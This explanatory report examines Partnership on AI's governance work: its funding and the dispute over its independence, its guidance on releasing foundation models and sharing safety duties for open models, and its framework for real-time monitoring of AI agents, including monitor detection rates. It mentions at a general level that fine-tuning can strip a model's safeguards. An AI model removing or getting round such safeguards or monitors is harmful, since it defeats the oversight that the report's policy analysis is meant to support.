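# Partnership on AI in 2024 and 2025: open models, agents and policy

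## What Partnership on AI is and how it makes its guidance

Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco that brings companies, universities, civil society groups and media organisations together to write guidance on artificial intelligence. It has no legal power. It publishes recommendations, many of them for the companies that build AI systems, and tries to persuade companies and governments to adopt them. PAI's *About Us* page describes it as "not a trade group or advocacy organization", meaning that it does not claim to speak for its corporate members or to campaign against them.

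Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM and Microsoft founded Partnership on AI (PAI) in September 2016. *Progress Through Partnership*, PAI's tenth-anniversary timeline, lists the same five founders. Apple took a board seat a few months later, and according to PAI's website, multi-year grants from all six companies first supported the organisation. Terah Lyons, a former White House technology adviser, ran PAI from 2017 until January 2021. Rebecca Finlay has been chief executive since October 2021. Jerremy Holland, a director of AI research at Apple, chaired the board in 2025. That December, people from Apple, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI held six of its seventeen seats. The other members included people from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the BBC, the Ford Foundation and two universities.

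PAI calls its member organisations partners. It had 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024, including 17 that joined that year, according to Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report*. Another 13 joined in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, and that year's partner list has about 140 names. Companies are a clear minority on the list, which includes UNICEF, the Associated Press, the Oxford Internet Institute and the Korea AI Safety Institute as well as Sony, Mastercard and OpenAI.

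Most of PAI's money comes from companies. PAI took in $9.02 million in 2024 and spent $8.37 million, according to Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), the form that American nonprofits file each year with the tax authority. Companies supplied 80% of the 2024 revenue, or roughly $7.2 million, and philanthropy supplied 14%. In 2025 companies supplied 53% and philanthropy 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The annual report gives no dollar total, and the latest tax return on PAI's website covers 2024, so it is unclear whether companies gave less, foundations gave more, or both.

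In 2023, PAI was still paying for work with money it had received in 2017 and 2018, most of it presumably from the six companies. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a page in its database of nonprofit tax filings, shows that PAI took in $17.7 million in those two years and spent less than $4 million of it. PAI then ran a deficit in each of the next five years, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million before it ran a surplus in 2024.

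### From committee to published guidance

Partnership on AI (PAI) sets out its tests for a new line of work in *How We Work*. Partners must have the skills and data to contribute, and must show commitment, for example through funding and engagement. The issue must need a public voice, and the work must fit with what PAI already does. PAI has a separate test for meetings, which is whether the topic needs technologists from companies to bring their expertise and hear from other sectors.

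*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) has the fullest record of the steps that follow. It advises organisations that train foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The work went through five stages.

1. A steering committee discussed the problem. Such a committee is a small group of invited partners and other experts that meets regularly, and PAI's committee on safety-critical AI held its first meetings on this subject in 2022.
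2. A workshop in April 2023, with IBM as co-host, formally opened the project.
3. A working group developed the text with PAI's staff over the summer. Of its fifteen listed members, eight worked for companies (Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), five for research institutes and policy groups, and two for PAI itself. Anthropic took part although it is not on PAI's partner lists for 2024 or 2025. People from more than 40 institutions contributed in some way.
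4. The public could then comment. Partnership on AI (2023) released the text in London on 24 October 2023 and took comments until 15 January 2024.
5. PAI responded. It had announced an updated version for spring 2024. In July of that year Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024), in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, took up open models in more detail, a subject that the comments had brought to the fore.

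Not every document goes through this long process. The July 2024 report came from a single workshop, which PAI and the software platform GitHub held on 11 April 2024 for more than 50 experts, and it has three named authors. After publication, PAI sometimes runs pilots in which an organisation compares its own practice with the recommendations, picks systems to improve and reports on the result. Supporters of PAI's framework on synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has made or altered, must each submit a case study of how they applied the framework.

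The finished guidance is advice, which PAI offered at the 2023 launch as "guidelines for voluntary action". PAI has also written that the guidance is not meant to replace regulation, and that readers should not take it as the view of the individual contributors or their organisations. The presence of a Meta or OpenAI employee in the working group is therefore evidence that the company helped with the drafting, but not that it agreed with every line, let alone promised to follow the recommendations.

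### The dispute over independence

Six large companies funded PAI's launch, and companies still supplied more than half of its income in 2025. Several of them train the models that PAI writes guidance about. The obvious objection is that such a body cannot press its funders hard, even if nobody rewrites drafts at their request. If partners' willingness to fund a line of work helps decide whether PAI takes it up, PAI is less likely to take up subjects that companies would rather avoid. If a text needs broad agreement among people who include the companies' own staff, the most demanding proposals are the most likely to be dropped. A company that dislikes the resulting guidance can also ignore it without penalty.

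Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, made a related complaint when it resigned from PAI in October 2020, after about a year as a member. It had joined in the hope of helping to create accountability mechanisms for harms to human rights. At the time, its *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* called ethical principles only a first step, which binding safeguards had to follow. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" within PAI, and that it had not found that PAI changed the attitude of member companies or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted human rights impact assessments and outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition for mass surveillance, and saw no prospect that PAI's publications would come into line with that approach. The letter does not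 mention PAI's funding.

Facial recognition was a difficult issue for PAI because its members were on both sides of it. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), two members, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while three others, the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had led or supported bans on it. PAI published an educational resource on the subject but took no position.

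Lyons, answering for PAI in the same article, said that it was a young organisation with only two years of programme work behind it and that changing industry practice takes a long time. She cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection contest that PAI oversaw. She also said that PAI's work on fairness had influenced companies, but declined to name the participants. On facial recognition, PAI decided case by case where it could have the most effect. This was a weak defence against the charge that companies had not changed, because joining a contest requires little of a company and outsiders could not check her other claims.

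There is a better case for involving the companies than the one Lyons made that week. The people who train foundation models know which tests they run, which safeguards fail and what each precaution costs. Outsiders who write guidance without them have to guess, and a company can then dismiss the result as unworkable. A company can't so easily dismiss a minimum standard that its own staff helped draft, and critics can use the published standard to judge the company. A shared standard also reduces the competitive risk of acting first, since a firm that adopts an expensive precaution alone may lose ground to its rivals. When PAI began the 2023 guidance, model providers faced little regulation and had agreed on few common practices, and waiting for legislators would have left that gap open.

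Some of PAI's support comes from people with no interest in protecting the companies. In her statement on the 2023 guidance, Esha Bhandari of the ACLU called for updated regulation, but she also called the guidance a critical contribution because it also covers models that nobody has yet used in a way that clearly triggers existing law. The ACLU, which had fought for the bans that Access Now wanted, stayed in PAI, and Bhandari joined the board in 2024. VentureBeat named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020, but none of them is on the list for 2025. The list alone doesn't show whether they left in protest or for another reason, such as a change of budget.

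PAI also reports that its own funders have adopted its guidance. In 2022, Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on data enrichment, which concern the treatment of workers who label and check data for AI systems. The same year, Meta cited PAI's norms on responsible publication when it released a language model, OPT-175B. These examples are more substantial than a contest entry, but they rest on PAI's own account. The MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI* gives a favourable account of the synthetic media framework and the companies that signed it, but this needs similar care because the foundation is on PAI's partner list.

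More recent evidence is mixed. In 2025 PAI set up an advisory council of researchers, the SAIGE Council, partly to protect the independence of its work. In 2026 it published a report on how 13 named model providers share information about the effects of their models. The providers included Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, five of PAI's six original funders. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), PAI found that several leading organisations were working out what to share and how, and that the rest were slow. PAI would probably not have published that if it could not criticise its funders. But Access Now had also complained about slow companies, and in July 2026 Finlay conceded part of the point. In the announcement by Partnership on AI (2026) of a new project to track progress, she said that the field of responsible AI has enough principles but lacks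 proof.

### The technical terms

A foundation model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that the developer's software adjusts during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model or change it by fine-tuning, which means training it on more data for a particular purpose. Researchers made a medical model, Meditron, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama. Fine-tuning can also remove the original developer's safeguards. Srikumar and colleagues note that it can make a model safer or less safe, depending on who does it and how.

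An open release makes a model's weights available for others to download, run and modify. Most of the leading open models still come with licence terms, which may depend on the number of users or their location, and many developers do not release their training data. A developer cannot take back an open release, because other people will already have copies of the weights.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers send requests to the developer's servers, usually through a website or an API (a channel by which one program calls another), and the developer can watch for abuse and cut a customer off. PAI has changed how it uses the word "closed". In its 2023 guidance, PAI called a model "restricted" if the public could use it only through the developer's servers, and "closed" if only staff and a few outside testers could use it. By July 2024, Srikumar and colleagues were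 calling the "restricted" kind "more closed".

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions with some autonomy, instead of only producing content. It might book a journey or edit a program's files. In 2023 PAI treated the ability to carry out commands directly in the real world as one possible characteristic of a frontier model, its category for systems well beyond the state of the art. In July 2024 PAI mentioned "agents" in a footnote, as assistants that would "eventually" perform complex tasks across applications. A little over a year later, PAI was publishing whole papers about agents.

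### Main outputs, October 2023 to December 2025

The days and months below come from Partnership on AI's press release, annual reports, *Resource Library* and *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Some items have only a year.

- 24 October 2023: *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, advice for model providers, in a version for public comment.
- July 2024: *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, on who should do what to make open models safer.
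- September 2024: AI Policy Forum in New York, ahead of the United Nations meetings there.
- 20 November 2024: *AI Safety in Practice*, on a workshop with the benchmarking group MLCommons.
- 26 November 2024: *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, on what the European Union could learn from the 2023 guidance.
- 2024: *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a comparison of documentation requirements in eight policy frameworks.
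- 2024: sixteen case studies from supporters of the synthetic media framework.
- 2025: *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a progress report on model providers' practice after release.
- 2025: *Decoding AI Governance*, a toolkit on norms, standards and rules.
- 2025: *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, on when agents need live monitoring.
- 2025: *AI Agents & Global Governance*, on agents and international rules.
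- 30 September 2025: *Preparing for AI Agent Governance*, on policy for agents.
- 13 November 2025: *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, on corporate reporting.

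## Dividing safety work among those who build, host and adapt open models

A model provider using PAI's October 2023 guidance specifies on PAI's website how capable its model is and how it plans to release it, then gets a list of practices. PAI defined three levels of capability and four types of release, which makes twelve combinations.

The lowest level of capability covers models with a narrow job and little scope for harm elsewhere, such as music generators. The middle level takes in the best-known models of 2023, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama, along with specialised models in fields such as biology where misuse could be serious. PAI kept the top level, "paradigm-shifting or frontier", for models well beyond the state of the art, and told providers to ask whether any of four signs applied:

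- The model can do significantly more than current systems.
- It has far more parameters than is usual, or took far more computing power to train.
- It shows an ability to teach itself that exceeds current AI.
- The provider lets it carry out commands or act directly in the real world.

The release types are open, restricted, closed and research. A research release shares a technique or demonstration that would need much more work before commercial use.

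All 22 of PAI's possible guidelines apply to a frontier model on restricted release. Its provider should, for example, write down testing plans before development starts, let outside researchers test the model, and set criteria for suspending or retiring it. Fewer guidelines apply to a narrow open model. Monitoring is optional for its provider and may involve little more than reading what users post in public forums.

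PAI advised providers of frontier models to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access", and to consider open release later if they could demonstrate adequate safeguards. It gave no list for open frontier models. In a staged release, a provider might start with a few trusted partners, then expand to a wider group of researchers and developers, and finally to the public, checking the effects before each step. PAI had placed GPT-4 and Llama a level lower, so this advice was meant for the successors of the leading models of the day, not for those models themselves.

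### From the provider to the value chain

PAI's 2023 list of the organisations involved in AI ran from suppliers of computing power to end users, but left out the hosting services that offer models for download and the adapters who modify them. This omission matters most for open models, where hosts and adapters may have more influence than the provider once the weights are released.

PAI already planned to look at shared responsibility when it launched the guidance, and the public comments gave it further reason to do so. In its November 2024 post *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, PAI recalled the main message of those comments, that responsibility extends beyond the provider as models become easier to obtain and adapt.

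In March 2024, before the workshop with GitHub, PAI responded to a request for comment from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the American agency that was studying open weights for the president (Partnership on AI, 2024). PAI argued that the government should place special restrictions on open models only where the best available evidence showed a marginal risk, meaning a risk beyond the one that closed models pose. It said open release could create such a risk because nobody can reverse it and monitoring afterwards is difficult. For frontier models, PAI repeated its advice to begin with restricted access.

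PAI held that governments should have evidence of extra danger before restricting open models, but that companies should hold back frontier models until they have evidence of safety. These different standards of proof are defensible because a company can end a delay at any time but can't undo an open release, though the approach depends on companies being willing to wait.

The workshop followed in April and the report on 11 July. Srikumar and colleagues divided the value chain, their term for everyone involved in building and using a model, into eight links:

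1. Compute and cloud providers, such as Nvidia and Amazon Web Services.
2. Data providers, such as Common Crawl.
3. Model providers, such as Meta with Llama 3, or Mistral.
4. Hosting services. GitHub shares model components, Civitai runs models for users, and Hugging Face does both.
5. Model adapters and optimisers, who fine-tune a model or make it run on other hardware.
6. Application developers, such as Midjourney.
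7. Distribution platforms, such as Facebook, YouTube and Apple's App Store.
8. Users, from finance companies to medical patients.

Evaluators such as METR and MLCommons work at several of these links. The links are listed in order for convenience, but some steps repeat or never happen, and one company can occupy several links. For instance, a host that runs models on its own servers can monitor their use much as an application developer can. It therefore makes sense to choose an organisation's safety measures based on what it does with a particular model.

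### The fifteen measures

The report has ten measures to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. Its appendix assigns each measure to one or more primary actors. Some measures also have secondary actors, who should consider, adapt or support the measure.

| Aim | Measure | Primary actors | Secondary actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Source and filter training data responsibly | Providers | Adapters |
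| Prevent | Evaluate safety and misuse, internally and externally | Providers | Adapters, application developers |
| Prevent | Disclose that content is AI-generated | Providers, application developers | None |
| Prevent | Give downstream developers guidance and tools | Providers | Adapters |
| Prevent | Publish a responsible AI licence | Providers | None |
| Prevent | Moderate hosted models | Hosts | None |
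| Prevent | Add safeguards for the specific use | Adapters, application developers | None |
| Prevent | Release in stages | Providers | None |
| Prevent | Build durable safeguards into the model | Providers | Adapters |
| Prevent | Add digital signatures or "fingerprints" | Providers | None |
| Detect | Monitor misuse, unintended use and feedback | Providers, application developers | Adapters, hosts |
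| Detect | Open channels for reporting incidents | Providers, hosts, application developers | Adapters |
| Respond | Enforce consequences for policy violations | Hosts, application developers | None |
| Respond | Set policies for incidents and for decommissioning models | Providers, hosts | Adapters |
| Respond | Develop and follow transparency reporting standards | Providers, hosts, application developers | None |

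Srikumar and colleagues write that people often overlook adapters, hosts and application developers, but their own table gives providers a primary role in 12 of its 15 measures, application developers in six, hosts in five and adapters in only one. That is little responsibility for adapters, given that safeguards are most likely to disappear at the adaptation stage, although more duties would hardly restrain an adapter who wants to remove them. The table gives no role to compute companies, data suppliers or distribution platforms.

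The authors call their summary table an "initial workshop consensus", say the secondary roles in it merit exploration, and leave open which actors suit which measures. They thank people from GitHub, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere, the Allen Institute for AI and the child-safety group Thorn, among others. The list of names is incomplete, but it includes nobody from Meta, Hugging Face or Civitai. The table does not show that the main hosts and providers have accepted this division of labour.

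### One harm followed through the chain

Srikumar and colleagues illustrate the approach with non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of people who have not agreed to them), which image models can now fake. Before releasing an image model openly, a provider can screen the training data for harmful content and add filters that block requests for such images. Screening should last longer because it affects the weights themselves, whereas someone running the model can often bypass a filter. But anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on the kind of image that the provider removed.

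Relying on adapters to maintain the model's filters works only if they are willing. An adapter building a tool for fashion designers can keep or strengthen the filters, but one who wants a tool for undressing people in photographs will weaken or remove them.

A host can ban models made for this purpose and take them down when somebody reports them. If it runs the models on its own servers, it can also watch how people use them. It can't do this once people have downloaded a model, and removing the model's page makes the model harder to find but leaves the downloaded copies in place. The host's penalties also depend on user accounts, so they affect people who upload models more than those who only download them.

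An application developer can detect such images and give users a way to report them. This protects against abuse of that application, but a person can run the model at home without using the application.

A social media platform can limit the spread of the images even after people have downloaded the model's weights, because it acts on the picture, whatever model produced it. It cannot reach pictures that people share privately. An open release weakens platforms' control less than any other actor's, yet platforms are responsible for none of the 15 measures.

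*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a 2023 Stanford policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, found little rigorous evidence that open models add to the risk of disinformation, biological weapons or targeted scam emails. It found better evidence of harm from fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It also pointed out that the image models used to make such material need far less computing power to train than the models that licensing proposals would cover. PAI's 2023 advice on staged release also leaves these models out, because it concerns only the top level of capability and an ordinary image model sits at the middle level.

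### Weaknesses that the authors admit

Srikumar and colleagues attach a difficulty to every measure, and some of the difficulties are severe.

- Filtering training data takes money and expertise. Harmful material is hard to find in very large datasets, especially if somebody has planted it there, and heavy filtering can conflict with the aim of representative data.
- Evaluators of an open model should try what an attacker would try, including fine-tuning it to behave as badly as possible. Such tests are expensive and may still miss ways to misuse the model. Outside testers help, but giving them access creates risks of its own.
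- Usually only the rightsholder can enforce a licence that forbids harmful uses. Such licences also conflict with the open-source norm against restricting use, and may push developers towards models with fewer conditions, so that the safest models lose users and investment.
- A host that reviews models before upload slows down developers who release many versions. It may also start to look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform.
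- Watermarks are hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated. In 2024, developers could not build one into a language model's weights. The software that runs the model has to add it, and a user with the weights can run the model without that step.
- A provider can stop distributing a model, and a host can stop offering it. Neither can shut down the systems that other people have already built with the weights.

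PAI defends such imperfect measures on the grounds that they create friction. Its March 2024 comment cites one of its own case studies, on open models and elections, in which precautions that depended on well-meaning developers had clear limits but could still slow the spread of harmful media. This seems plausible for somebody acting on impulse, who may give up after a few failed attempts, but less convincing for an organised group that has the resources to keep trying. Srikumar and colleagues do not estimate how much any of the 15 measures would reduce harm, so a provider with a limited budget cannot use the report to decide where to start.

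### Misuse and reckless use

The paper separates misuse, which is deliberate, from reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed action. A fraudster who strips out a model's safeguards to write scam messages is misusing it. A clinic that builds an advice tool on a model without reading about its limitations is using it recklessly. The paper cites GitHub's submission to NTIA for the idea of reckless use.

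Reckless use and misuse need different remedies. Clear documentation and ready-made filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard, can help the clinic, but the fraudster will ignore them. Srikumar and colleagues therefore want product safety to cover both problems. Product safety means designing models and applications to minimise risks to individual users. For misuse, they also want public safety measures outside the model, such as security protocols at biological laboratories or teaching people to recognise false media. Bommasani and colleagues had reached a similar view from the evidence on particular harms. They suggested that screening the buyers of biological sequences may do more good than restricting models, because a would-be maker of a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

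This division is convenient for companies because it passes much of the hardest problem, and its cost, to governments and the public. It also reflects the technical fact that a provider cannot repair copies it does not control. The authors compare open models with encrypted messaging, where studies found that services can often limit abuse without reading messages. The comparison is limited because a messaging company can still close an account, whereas a model on a private computer needs no account.

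### The checklists of November 2024

On 26 November 2024 PAI published three checklists for providers. The one for open release, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, applies to models at the middle level of capability and repeats the July report's measures, actors and admitted weaknesses almost word for word. The checklist for frontier models on restricted release keeps the 2023 format of separating baseline practices, the suggested minimum, from recommended practices that go further. The open-release checklist does not separate them. Because PAI has not said which measures make up its minimum for open models, critics will find it hard to show that a provider fell below it.

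The remaining checklist is for frontier models in closed deployment, meaning that a company uses them internally or builds them into its products without releasing them. None of its eight guidelines concerns monitoring after deployment, although a model inside a popular product can reach many people.

PAI published no checklist for open release of a frontier model, the combination that people argue about most.

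### What happened next

Bommasani and colleagues summarised PAI's 2023 guidance as a recommendation against open release of the most capable models. PAI's wording was milder, as PAI asked for a cautious start and allowed for open release later. The difference is small for a provider that wants to publish the weights now, because the guidance is still to wait.

The underlying disagreement is about what to do while evidence is scarce. Bommasani and colleagues stressed the benefits of open models, including competition, outside scrutiny and research that is impossible without the weights. IAPS's *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which introduces a paper led by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, acknowledges similar benefits but warns of a growing potential for misuse. Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) argues that cost and trade secrets are unlikely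 to confine the best models to their current developers, citing a report that Databricks had trained a competitive language model for $10 million. If that is right, holding a model back through a staged release can only delay wider access to such models. The delay may still be useful if the provider uses it to find dangerous capabilities and warn the people who would have to defend against them.

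The American government supported openness in an NTIA report published on 30 July 2024, less than three weeks after PAI's. According to Finlay and Surman (2024), in *Innovation & Safety Are Products of Open Source*, the NTIA report found that the government should keep supporting an open AI ecosystem and gather the information needed for later decisions. PAI and others had asked for much the same in March. PAI had endorsed an open letter led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, whose president is Surman. Finlay, PAI's chief executive, went further in the article than PAI's guidance had. She and Surman wrote that AI "must be built in the open" and did not repeat the advice that frontier models should begin under restricted access.

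PAI's November 2024 post urged the drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to revise their rules regularly, tailor them to the type of model and release, and cover hosts, adapters and application developers as well as providers. The obligations that the code supports took effect on 2 August 2025. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the code as a set of measures that providers can take to comply, so it largely leaves out the work of everyone else in the chain, which was PAI's main addition in 2024.

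European law has an exemption for open models that are freely licensed and whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, an analysis by the law firm BCLP, notes that the exemption excludes models with systemic risk and models licensed only for research or non-commercial use. The licensing rule may discourage staged release, because a provider that first offers its weights only to researchers would not qualify, while one that publishes the same model without such limits might.

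PAI's definition of a frontier model is unclear about open models that can act as agents. In its 2024 checklists, PAI added the words "agentic AI" to the fourth sign of a frontier model, the ability to act in the real world. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, both released in the summer of 2025, have open weights and can use software tools. If the fourth sign alone is enough, these models count as frontier even where closed models outperform them, and PAI advises restricting access at first. If a frontier model must also be well ahead of the state of the art, they do not count, and the ordinary open-release checklist applies. A provider that publishes only the weights can also argue that it has not released an agent, because PAI refers to actions through "released interfaces or applications". Until PAI settles this, its guidance will not be much use to developers of open agents.

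The safeguards have not lasted well either. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models deliberately stripped of every safeguard, and that removing the safeguards takes little skill or money. The number of versions does not show how many people use them to cause harm, and some users will be researchers. Srikumar and colleagues had asked hosts to make models set up to do harm harder to find and use, but they did not say whether a model without safeguards counts as one.

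Evidence that anyone adopted the 15 measures is weak. GitHub, a host and co-organiser of the workshop, is the obvious candidate. In *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI*, GitHub called the report "an important step forward" and said that it periodically updates its platform policies, but it did not commit to any of the measures. GitHub also asked for comments on a proposed policy change to deal with tools for making fake intimate images and disinformation. PAI wants hosts to do this sort of moderation, but GitHub did not present the proposal as a response to PAI.

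Meta's case is similar. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research and vice-chair of PAI's board, praised the 2023 guidance in PAI's launch announcement without promising to follow it. Meta does offer safety tools to developers who use its models, but it launched them in December 2023, before the workshop. PAI said in 2023 that it would bring together a group to apply the guidance and report on examples each year. Such reports would be better evidence than praise if they showed what each company had changed.

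## Deciding when an AI agent needs real-time monitoring, and preparing rules for agents

Partnership on AI's *AI Agents* topic page lists three papers from September 2025. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published on the 11th, helps companies decide which agents to monitor in real time. The other two, published on the 16th and the 30th, are for policymakers.

Partnership on AI (PAI) is concerned that an agent's mistakes take effect directly. In an example from its blog post *Agents of Change*, a chatbot that fails gives a customer a list of the wrong restaurants, but an agent that fails may book one of them. PAI therefore recommends real-time failure detection, meaning automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or calls in a person.

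The report described prototypes that schedule meetings and book flights. By August 2026, however, 56% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents in a VentureBeat survey were letting them make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*).

Thirteen people wrote the failure detection report, including three who worked for PAI. The others came from OpenAI; Microsoft; GitHub, which Microsoft owns; the Alan Turing Institute; Stanford; Carnegie Mellon and the Allen Institute for AI; the University of Richmond's law school; the Center for Democracy and Technology; the Center for a New American Security; and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET also gave PAI a seed grant for its continuing work on monitoring. OpenAI and Microsoft sell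 agents and would bear some of the cost of monitoring them, but Microsoft could also profit from monitoring because it sells tools for it.

### Rating an agent

A company can apply the report in three steps.

1. Place the agent on PAI's scale, which ranks agents by how much they influence their digital environment. The report concerns Levels 3 to 5, where an agent acts autonomously over several steps and an early mistake can cause later ones.
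2. Rate the stakes of the agent's actions, how easily somebody can reverse them, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do.
3. Choose checks to run before the agent acts, while it acts, and across a series of steps. PAI recommends using several layers because no single check catches every kind of failure.

Other organisations number their levels differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, for instance, has five levels based on the user's role, from operator to observer. A supplier's claim that its product is "level 3" is therefore not enough to show whether PAI's report applies.

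PAI gives illustrative examples for the second step:

| Factor | More need for monitoring | Less need for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive personal or financial data; messages that could create legal liability; work in regulated high-risk fields or affecting health and safety; changes to critical code | Scheduling, summaries, and content such as CVs and websites |
| Reversibility | Payments, deleting or overwriting data, sending messages | Work in a test environment; actions through outside services that allow some reversal |
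| Affordances | Choosing and combining tools, memory between sessions, extended planning | Fixed tools and workflows, memory of the current episode only |

The approach borrows from industries where failures can kill people. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (RWATimes, 2026), a newsletter's summary of the report, highlights the car industry, which rates hazards by severity, exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and controllability (whether the driver can still avoid the harm). Of PAI's three factors, stakes resemble severity and reversibility roughly matches controllability, but none measures exposure. This is a weakness for agents that deal with thousands of customers, because a small error can add up to a large loss. The summary also draws a lesson from backup systems, which are useful only if something detects the failure and switches them on.

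### A refund agent and a scheduling agent

Suppose an online shop uses one agent to handle refunds and another to schedule meetings. The refund agent reads a complaint, looks up the order, decides whether the shop's policy covers the case, pays the customer and sends an email. The scheduling agent reads staff calendars, finds a free time and sends invitations. Both act over several steps without a person approving each one, so PAI's framework plausibly covers both.

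| | Refund agent | Scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | High, because it sees financial data and its emails could create legal liability | Low, unless calendars reveal sensitive matters such as medical appointments |
| Reversibility | Poor, because it pays out money and sends messages | Mixed, because it can move a meeting but can't unsend an invitation |
| Affordances | Constrained if it follows a fixed workflow, but not if it chooses its own tools or remembers customers between sessions | Constrained if it can use only the calendar |
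| Checks before acting | Compare the decision with the order and the policy; get a person to approve large refunds | Look for clashes; ask before inviting outsiders |
| Checks while acting | Confirm the amount and recipient; block duplicate payments | Confirm the list of recipients |
| Checks across steps | Look for repeated claims and for decisions that drift from the policy | Review a sample of logs now and then |

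The refund agent needs real-time monitoring even if the shop limits what it can do. The scheduling agent doesn't need continuous monitoring, but the shop should rate it again if it gains access to email or the ability to pay for venues.

The shop should check the refund agent's emails as well as its payments, because a wrong answer alone can cause legal trouble, as it did for Air Canada. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recounts how the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, but the airline refused the refund because its policy didn't allow late claims. He then took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia.

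Refusals also need checking, because a monitor that watches only payments will miss every customer the agent wrongly turns down. Paying such a customer later may not fully reverse the mistake, since the customer may have needed the money in the meantime. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) makes this point about actions that somebody can compensate for afterwards. It sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility, which is more precise than PAI's two columns, and warns against using reversibility as a substitute for severity.

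### What monitors catch and what they cost

PAI warned that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with alarms or miss critical failures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested a cheaper approach on 2,823 agent runs. The researchers trained small monitors on records of healthy runs to flag unusual behaviour, instead of asking a second language model to judge every step. The monitors took about 200 microseconds per step, roughly a thousandth of the time a call to a judging model takes. They detected 71% of failures with a false-alarm limit of 5%.

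Suppose those rates apply to whole runs and 200 of the shop's 10,000 refund runs fail, which is an invented failure rate. The monitor would catch 142 failures, miss 58 and raise 490 false alarms, so fewer than one in four of the 632 alarms would be real. If 2,000 runs failed instead, 1,420 of the 1,820 alarms would be real. As the agent becomes more reliable, a larger share of the alarms are false, and staff may start to ignore them when failures are rare and unexpected.

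The shop also couldn't assume a monitor trained elsewhere would work. The researchers measured how well monitors ranked failed runs above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor moved to a new deployment scored 0.527 before recalibration and 0.885 after it. Rankings held up better on two outside datasets, at 0.745 and 0.779, but each deployment still needed its own records of healthy runs to set the alarm, and a new agent has few of these records.

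Simple fixed checks did better than the trained monitor in a direct comparison. One check recalculated the agent's stated total from the results its tools had returned. It caught 60% of failures, and 96% when combined with a check that the agent had made every required tool call, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The trained monitor caught 54%, with a false-alarm rate of 17%. Fixed checks suit refunds, where the shop knows the right sum and the necessary steps, but they are less useful for an agent doing open-ended research.

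The researchers also rolled back each flagged run and tried again. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% when they only resampled, and raised the agents' success rate from 52% to 73%. But a sent email can't be rolled back, and a shop may struggle to recover a payment, so the refund agent's main checks have to come before it pays or writes to anyone.

These results may not carry over to the best agents of late 2026. The study used three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose failures included getting stuck in loops and inventing results. A stronger agent may make fewer obvious mistakes, so the monitor would have to catch subtler ones. Results also vary between methods. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) tested different monitors on an artificial workload and reported a null result on error detection.

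### The missing records

A monitor can check only what the agent's software records. To check a refund, it needs the order details the agent received, the amount the agent sent to the payment tool, and the tool's reply. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software kit such as LangGraph or CrewAI that connects a model to its tools, so the framework largely determines what the monitor can check.

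Partnership on AI dates *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, by Madhulika Srikumar and Eric Mibuari, to 7 October 2026. According to Partnership on AI's summary, the paper found that today's agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records companies need to monitor agents. This is a serious difficulty for the 2025 procedure, because a company can rate its agent correctly and choose sensible checks but lack the data to run them.

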